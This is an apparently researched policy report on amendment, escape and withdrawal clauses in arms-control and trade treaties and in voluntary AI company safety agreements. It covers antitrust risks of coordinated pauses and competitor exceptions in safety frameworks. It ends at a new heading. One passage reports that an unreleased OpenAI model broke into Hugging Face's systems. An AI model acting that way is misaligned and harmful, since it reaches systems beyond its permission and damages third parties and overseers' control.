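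Letting a treaty body change numerical limits without an amendment works only while the changes don't alter the treaty's basic effect. The whaling commission used its power over catch limits to set them at zero, which changed what the convention did for its members more than most amendments could. Changing a cap on AI training could have a similarly large effect. A cap of 10^20 operations would ban nearly all modern AI development, while a cap of 10^35 would permit anything. The parties could prevent such changes by, for example, letting a majority move the cap by no more than a factor of ten in a year and requiring an amendment for anything larger.

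### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A one-way design makes it easier to tighten commitments than to loosen them. The Montreal Protocol lets each party take stricter measures than it requires, but not weaker ones. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets a state revise its national target at any time with a view to making it more ambitious. Laurens recommends flexible targets of this kind because they let states raise their ambition as circumstances change.

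A treaty rule can also become hard to reverse even if no one designed it that way. The whaling commission needed three-quarters of the votes to adopt the zero catch limit, and it needs the same majority to raise it, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the ban. The 1982 decision called for a review by 1990 and for the commission to consider other limits, but no later majority has been large enough to end the moratorium.

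This asymmetry is appealing for a dangerous technology because the harm from a cap that is too loose may be irreversible, while a cap that is too tight mostly delays benefits. For example, a treaty among twelve states might require seven votes to lower a cap and nine to raise it. But mistaken tightenings accumulate if nobody can undo them. If each yearly review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly tightening the cap, the chance of at least one such mistake within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Parties that expect every cut to last may resist even justified ones.

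Making the quick tightening temporary could ease that fear. Seven votes could lower the cap for a year, after which it would return to its old level unless nine states voted to keep the reduction. The parties could then respond to a warning before they were sure of it, but they would need a larger majority to keep the lower cap if the warning proved right.

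## What happened when parties used escape and withdrawal clauses?

A party that cannot get a rule changed may try to leave the agreement instead. Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a party to withdraw if it follows the treaty's own withdrawal clause or if all the parties consent. A state must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars states from withdrawing. A state that qualifies for an exception must still give at least twelve months' notice. Developers can release a new generation of models in that time, so drafters of an AI treaty who want a shorter notice period must include one in the text.

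Article 62 also lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an AI treaty might meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument would probably fail. Negotiators would almost certainly have discussed outsiders, so the change would have been foreseen. A cap on training would also require the same of members as before, even though obeying it had become more dangerous.

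Leaving out a withdrawal clause doesn't reliably keep states in a treaty. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s, though neither organization's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) notes that all of them returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part for a while.

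### How often do states leave?

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent, of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945.

These figures include many routine exits. For example, a state that ratifies a new labour convention may automatically leave an older one on the same subject. The figures exclude treaties between two states and exit notices that a state cancelled before they took effect, so they omit two of the best-known exits in arms control.

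Helfer asks why a government would leave a treaty openly when it could often cheat in secret. One reason is that using a treaty's withdrawal clause is lawful, so the other parties can't treat the exit as a breach or use the treaty's sanctions. Threatening to leave can also win concessions. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both.

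But a state that withdraws loses its vote and its access to the information members share. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that withdrawal also harms cooperation on other agreements. In a draft of the study, Schmidt estimated that members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. That might deter a government from leaving a minor treaty, but it is a small loss compared with the advantage of a lead in weapons or AI.

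The five cases below all concern weapons, where the stakes are closer to those of an AI agreement than in most of Helfer's data.

| Agreement | Who left or suspended | Notice required | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | Three months | Continued for the others |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States, 2002 | Six months | Ended |
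| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan, notice given in 1934 | Two years | Ended for all five parties |
| New START | Russia, 2023 | Three months for withdrawal; no clause on suspension | Continued without inspections until it expired in 2026 |
| Landmine convention | Five European states, 2025–26 | Six months | Continued for the others |

### North Korea's two withdrawals

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a country withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its most important national interests at risk. The country must describe those events in its notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

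In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and they asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It objected to a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and accused the inspectors of bias. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. Talks with the United States led to an October 1994 deal in which North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities and the United States agreed to arrange for new nuclear power plants.

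The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a uranium weapons programme. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported at the time that North Korea's ruling party spoke of avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq". According to the nuclear security organization NTI, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April, three months after the declaration. But neither the treaty's parties nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

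Bunn and Timerbaev, two of the treaty's negotiators, one American and one Soviet, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that North Korea's reasons never met the test in the withdrawal clause. They point out that military exercises like those North Korea cited were common and had nothing to do with nuclear proliferation, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also explain that the drafters required notice to the Security Council so that it could act if a withdrawal threatened peace. But the Council can act only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the action, and China would not support an order to North Korea in 1993 or 2003.

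North Korea also kept what it had gained as a member. In 2005 the European Union proposed that a state leaving the NPT should have to keep its peaceful nuclear facilities under inspection and stop using equipment from other countries, but the parties did not agree. Helfer notes that some investment treaties do impose lasting duties, protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Members of an AI agreement who share chips or security methods could likewise require a departing member to return the chips or keep them under inspection, but they could not take back knowledge of the security methods.

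The NPT's withdrawal clause may soon be tested again. In October 2026 Iran was still a member, but withdrawal was on its parliament's agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reported that supporters' reasons include attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities and the alleged use of inspections for spying. In mid-November a senior lawmaker was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a serious national demand in Iran* (2026). Attacks on nuclear sites are much more clearly related to the treaty's subject than a routine military exercise was.

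### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Neither the other side nor the Security Council had a role in that decision.

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. So the United States left because it wanted a technology that the treaty restricted, which is also the most likely reason for a party to leave an agreement that caps AI training.

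The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so it ended when the United States left. The withdrawal also ended START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons, because Russia's parliament had approved it on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Bunn and Timerbaev think the United States probably offered a replacement for START II, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, partly to make up for its withdrawal. The six months' notice gave the two governments time to limit the damage, although Russia could not stop the withdrawal.

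### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size and total tonnage of their battleships. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five on or after that date by giving two years' notice, and did not have to give a reason. The five then had to meet within a year.

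On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest date allowed. Japan objected to a ratio that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The treaty already had other flexibility provisions, including a conference after eight years to consider new technology and an escape clause that let a country at war suspend most of its duties. But Japan's complaint was about its share of the total tonnage, and the other countries would not accept equality.

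The two-year notice period left enough time to negotiate a replacement treaty. Japan walked out of those talks in January 1936, and in March the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that let them exceed its limits if an outsider did. The notice period also helped Japan, because its engineers could design larger ships before the old limits expired. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old treaty had allowed. An AI developer could similarly use a notice period to buy chips and plan a large training run to begin on the day its obligations ended. A notice clause might therefore need to restrict some preparations as well as training.

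### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in full in 2021. Either country could withdraw because of extraordinary events, but no clause let a party suspend the treaty.

Russia announced a suspension of New START anyway in February 2023. It accused the United States of not complying with the treaty and objected to Western support for Ukraine. The two governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia now refused to resume them. It also stopped sharing data, but promised to stay within the treaty's weapons limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention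 on the Law of Treaties* lets one side suspend a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other, but no court ruled on whether there had been one.

The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspections to confirm that the parties were keeping to its limits. A similar suspension of inspections would be especially harmful in an AI agreement, where a promise to stay below a compute cap means little without access to the data centres. Drafters could let a party suspend the cap first and inspections last, so that the others would at least know what the suspending party was training.

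### Leaving the landmine convention

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full. Unusually, if the state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends, Article 20 delays the withdrawal until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule, which also keeps states bound when they are most tempted to break their promises.

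Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, citing the military threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. None of them was at war, so the restriction did not apply. It did apply to Ukraine, which instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no suspension clause, and several other parties objected.

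Article 20 therefore gave nervous states a reason to leave while they still could. An AI agreement that barred exit during a security crisis would have the same side effect. Governments that saw a crisis coming might leave before it began, and the agreement would lose members shortly before it was most needed.

### An escape that keeps the party inside

World trade rules let a government suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Under the safeguards clause, a government may restrict imports of a product if it investigates and finds that a surge in imports is causing or threatening serious injury to a domestic industry. Since 1995, safeguards have been limited to four years at first and usually eight in total, and a government must gradually loosen any that lasts more than a year.

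The government is also supposed to offer its trading partners compensation. If they can't agree on any within 30 days, the partners may raise their own barriers by an equivalent amount. But they generally have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules. A government with a genuine problem can therefore get some relief without immediately facing new barriers to its exports.

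Governments used the original safeguards clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Helfer, but compensation and retaliation gradually became trivial. The need to prove their case came to restrain governments instead, since other members could challenge it before the WTO. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, by contrast, the penalty alone discourages casual use of an escape clause.

The United States lost such a challenge over the steel tariffs it introduced in March 2002. It removed them in December 2003, when the European Union was about to retaliate, and it stayed in the WTO throughout. The dispute ended and the trade rules survived, but the unlawful tariffs lasted 21 months and nobody had to repay the exporters. A developer that wrongly exceeded a training cap for that long could build and sell several new models. An AI agreement would need much faster rulings, or a rule that developers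 must get approval before exceeding the cap.

### Who judges, and what does notice achieve?

No neutral body decided whether the reasons for leaving were good enough in any of the arms control cases. The ABM Treaty left the decision to the departing party, and the Security Council could not agree on North Korea. The trade system had judges, but their rulings mattered partly because the winning side could retaliate with tariffs. A panel that reviewed withdrawals from an AI treaty could not force a powerful state to stay, but it could tell the other parties whether the state had a real grievance that they could fix or was looking for an excuse.

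Advance notice of withdrawal helped only when the other parties could use the time. The United States and Russia replaced one treaty with another in six months, while Japan's partners could not change its mind in two years. The four months' notice that Finke proposes for an AI treaty would be enough to start negotiations but probably not to build a large data centre from scratch. The remaining members would be safer if they already had spare capacity or a plan for responding to a withdrawal.

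Drafters also have to decide what happens to the remaining parties when one leaves. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty with many parties doesn't end merely because departures take it below the number it needed to enter into force. International organizations also usually survive when a member leaves, though a founder's exit can hasten their end (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024). But an AI cap that continued after a leading developer left would restrain only the more cautious developers. If the cap instead ended automatically for everyone, as the naval treaty did, the departing developer would face unrestrained rivals, which might persuade it to stay. But one party could then release all the others from the cap. A middle course is to give the remaining parties a short period to decide whether to continue, similar to the one whaling states get after another government objects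 to a new limit.

### Did exit clauses make these agreements possible or fragile?

The best evidence that withdrawal clauses made agreements possible comes from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. The NPT's drafters took their withdrawal clause from this treaty. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, American negotiators needed a right to withdraw to win the Senate's consent, because China was likely to start testing and would not join. The first American and British draft listed specific grounds for withdrawal, including a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want any wording that hinted at China, so they agreed on the vaguer "extraordinary events". China tested a bomb above ground in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty, and no party has ever left it.

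The ABM and naval treaties support the opposite view, since each ended because one party used its right to leave. North Korea's first notice also shows how a party can use a withdrawal clause to bargain. North Korea announced that it was leaving, reversed the decision, and was soon negotiating for new power plants. If other parties expect such threats, they have less reason to make demanding commitments of their own.

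However, stricter clauses probably would not have held these parties for long. North Korea was refusing inspections before it gave notice in 1993, and Russia suspended New START even though no clause allowed it. If Japan had had no right to leave, it might have built the *Yamato* in violation of the treaty. Helfer's finding that states have withdrawn from few treaties is not conclusive either, since states may stay in a treaty only because it demands little of them.

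The clauses probably did more to bring states in than to drive them out, but that is less reassuring for an AI agreement. The test ban could survive without China because the American and Soviet arsenals were far larger. A cap on AI training would have a few essential members, and if one left, the others might have only months before they had to choose between leaving too and falling behind.

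## What do the joint agreements signed by AI companies say about change and exit?

The joint agreements signed by AI companies contain few provisions for change or exit. They commit the companies to safety procedures, such as testing and audits, and none yet caps training. Procedures become outdated more slowly than numerical limits, so they need less correction. Most of the agreements are also voluntary, so a company can change course or leave without invoking a clause.

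### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

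Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
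3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. On legislation, the accord goes no further than to say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The companies committed to the four layers whether or not a law requires them.

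The accord has no provision on amendment, review, escape, withdrawal or breach. Without an amendment clause, it is unclear who could change the text. Trump signed it too, so the companies might need the president's agreement as well as one another's. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the accord to "a constitution". Unlike the accord, the US Constitution has an article on how to amend it.

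The regular meetings are the closest thing to a review clause, but they are for setting standards, and nobody is required to re-examine the accord itself. The line on legislation also gives no date or event that would lead the signatories to ask for a law.

A withdrawal clause would have been useful even in a voluntary accord, because it could have required companies to give notice. Without one, a company could end its auditor's contract and the other five might not learn of it for months, if at all.

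The accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Other law may fill a little of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. A signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would take a legal risk, but one that openly dismissed its auditor probably would not.

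These omissions do less damage than they would in a cap on training, because a company loses little when a rival skips an audit but could lose its market if a rival secretly exceeded a cap. The largest developers were also already doing most of what the accord requires. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many of them already had internal safety teams. Johns's model predicts formal flexibility mainly in agreements that require a lot, so its absence here is unsurprising. The companies get most of their flexibility from vague wording, since each can decide what counts as a "robust" control.

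### Dates added after signature

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set some.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
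| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for its controls and, if possible, held a board committee meeting to review its compliance |

The parties thus filled in details 65 days after signing, without amending the text. Deferring the details let six competitors agree on a single page in September, when an argument over audit dates might have kept some from signing. They could settle the dates once they had a better idea of how long the work would take.

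But no rule governed the process. The accord gives the task force no role, and it does not require all six companies to accept a new detail. In December the parties made a vague promise more precise, but they could postpone the same deadlines at another meeting, and a company that missed one would face no penalty. The commitments also differ in strength, since the companies "agreed" to hire auditors by the end of the year but will only "aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January.

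The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company should hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the controls against. The board's first review is due on the same day as the standards, so some directors may review a system that has barely started operating. They would learn more from a second review some months later, but the statement CNA reported sets no date for one.

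### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Earlier voluntary agreements contained slightly more about change. In July and September 2023, the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from fifteen AI companies. The July commitments had a sunset clause tied to an event instead of a date. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

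The weakness of such a clause is that people can disagree about whether the event has happened, and the 2023 text named nobody to decide. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but California's SB 53 now covers some of the same issues for the largest developers. A company could argue that the state law had replaced its promise. Another could reply that one state's law does not count, or that it covers too few of the issues.

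The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The signatories came from several regions and included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised that it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

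The Seoul text also let signatories change their methods. Because the science was still developing, a company's approach could "evolve" if the company publicly explained the change and its reasons. A company could therefore replace an outdated test without its rivals' permission, and outsiders would have a chance to see whether the new test was weaker. However, each company also set its own thresholds, so it could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross and still comply if it gave reasons.

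The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By that spring, twelve of the twenty had done so. The others faced no penalty, because the commitments provided for none. Lawmakers later made part of the Seoul promise compulsory through SB 53 and European law, although the Seoul text did not require this. The White House Accord also suggests that voluntary promises can turn into law.

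### The European code

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties are legally binding on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

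Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. The signatories do not control its revision either. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to encourage and facilitate the code's review and adaptation, especially as new technical standards appear. A company that dislikes a revision cannot veto it. But it can decline to follow the new version, and no provision of the Act binds a company that signed an earlier version to the new commitments.

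The Act also lets companies rely on the code to show compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that serves the same purpose in European law. Its drafters could therefore write down the best methods available in 2025 without expecting them to last for decades.

Each company also reviews its own rules. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer of the most capable models must assess its safety framework at least once a year and send any update to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days. The developer can thus change its methods much faster than the AI Office could revise the code.

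A company that leaves the code is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that leaves the White House Accord, by contrast, has no remaining duties under it.

| Agreement | Amendment | Review | Escape | Withdrawal or expiry | Breach |
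|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | None | Lasts until regulation covers much the same issues | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company may change its approach if it explains why | None for the shared text | None | None | None |
| EU code, 2025 | AI Office facilitates adaptation | AI Office encourages review; companies reassess their own frameworks yearly | None | Companies may leave, but the AI Act still binds them | Fines for breaching the Act |
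| White House Accord, 2026 | None | None, though companies meet regularly on standards | None | None | None |

None of the four agreements has an escape clause. A company has little need for one in the three American and Seoul agreements, because it can break its commitments without penalty. Signatories to the EU code face fines under the AI Act, so a company that could not comply in an emergency would have to persuade the AI Office to be lenient.

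### A standards authority modelled on financial regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could change shared rules more systematically. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No news outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December.

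The fullest account of the design is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. This might supply the detail missing from the White House Accord, although three of the accord's six companies are not among the authority's founders.

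As of September, the working group had not decided on the membership rules, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. Meta and many developers of openly available models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Whoever defines a frontier model will therefore also decide which competitors have to undergo evaluation.

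The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government might soon agree on such a regulator. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then went ahead without the government.

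The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees changes to FINRA's rules. After FINRA's board approves a change, FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. It can extend that period to 90 days, and with formal proceedings the decision can take up to 240 days. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with securities law, even if it would have preferred a different rule.

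Some changes, including many to fees and administration, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days and then decide whether to approve them. An AI authority could use the same method for test lists and numerical thresholds. A tighter threshold would apply immediately, and a government agency would have 60 days to stop it if the authority had made a mistake or tried to exclude a competitor. A looser threshold could wait for approval, since loosening one by mistake might be harder to reverse.

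A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so it can't resign to escape a rule without giving up most of its business. Members of the AI authority could resign and keep selling AI models unless a law or major customers required membership. Without such a requirement, the authority's founders might avoid strict rules for fear that members would quit.

### Why companies may need legal cover

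An agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly might be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that they condemn some kinds automatically, such as agreements among rivals to limit what they produce. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

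Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an AI pause, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but companies would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

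The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
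| The companies agree with one another to pause | High, and a court might condemn the agreement automatically |
| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears |

A lawsuit soon showed that the risk was real. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (another name for Musk's company) publicly agreed. Days later, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A court may therefore have to decide whether public expressions of support amount to an agreement.

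Even a small loss per customer could lead to large damages. If a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $600 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, which would bring the total to $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies could be liable for all of it.

### The dispute over a waiver

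Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get access to each company similar to what an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as saying the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

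OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Some antitrust experts also argued that existing law already allows cooperation to prevent catastrophes, and pointed to official guidance that lets companies share information about cyber threats. This view is easier to defend when two companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw than when they agree to delay their next models until they fix it, because only the delay restricts what they can sell.

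The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Together, the two could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under the protection of a waiver. The request may have grown since Amodei's essay. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

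The critics have a strong point about incentives. A company that is ahead benefits if everyone slows down, because its existing products stay competitive for longer. An agreement to slow down could therefore reduce a real danger and also protect its signers' profits. A waiver could address this by requiring published terms, independent evidence of danger and a fixed end date, so the companies would have to justify the restriction again before renewing it.

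### How antitrust law affects flexibility

Antitrust law makes the design problems from earlier sections harder to solve. Notification, verification and penalties for defection help a pause hold, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a party incurs a penalty when it uses an escape clause. If an AI developer that exceeded a cap had to pay the others, the payments could look like the fines a cartel imposes on members that produce too much.

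Revising a limit creates a further risk, because each time rivals vote to lower it, they decide again how much each of them may develop. A waiver that covered only the original limit would not clearly protect the new one. To be useful over several years, the waiver would have to cover the procedure for changing the limit, and regulators would probably want to review each change before it took effect.

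The Trump administration's involvement in the White House Accord does not solve this problem. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not justify a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had tacitly approved it. The deadlines set in December probably carry little risk, since they concern audits and not the supply of AI models. But Crowell & Moring notes that the accord's regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Ferguson, who is wary of exemptions, is one of the four leaders of the task force whose members met the companies.

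Formal oversight can provide more protection from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit over a decision by the New York Stock Exchange that the SEC had no power to review. In 1975 it rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC supervised them. A standards authority without government oversight would be closer to the 1963 case. By leaving the government out, its founders gained the freedom to change their rules quickly but may have given up the best legal protection for rules that restrict development.

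A company that acts alone avoids most of the antitrust risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It can slow down, publish its reasons and change its mind later. However, Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A public offer like this is harder to classify, because supporters see it as a safety policy but a plaintiff could call it an invitation to agree.

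## What happens when a company's safety promise depends on its rivals?

A company that offers to pause if others pause treats its rivals' caution as a reason to be more cautious itself. Some safety policies also contain a competitor exception, which lets a company loosen a safeguard because a rival has acted less carefully. The company decides for itself whether the rival has done so. It can also loosen a promise by rewriting the rest of its policy without anyone else's consent.

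### OpenAI's exception

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented dangers, also needs them during development.

The competitor exception, introduced in April 2025, applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote when it announced the change, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

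- OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
- It must judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The second condition is easiest to meet when the rival has behaved worst, because if a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers most of what they want, a second such model gives them little more. The fourth condition sets a minimum that falls whenever the rival's safeguards weaken.

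A careless rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never uses the exception to formally adjust its requirements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. That could change an ordinary release decision.

OpenAI may change or drop the exception. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement. The model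 had apparently reached the threshold before OpenAI finished the rewrite.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

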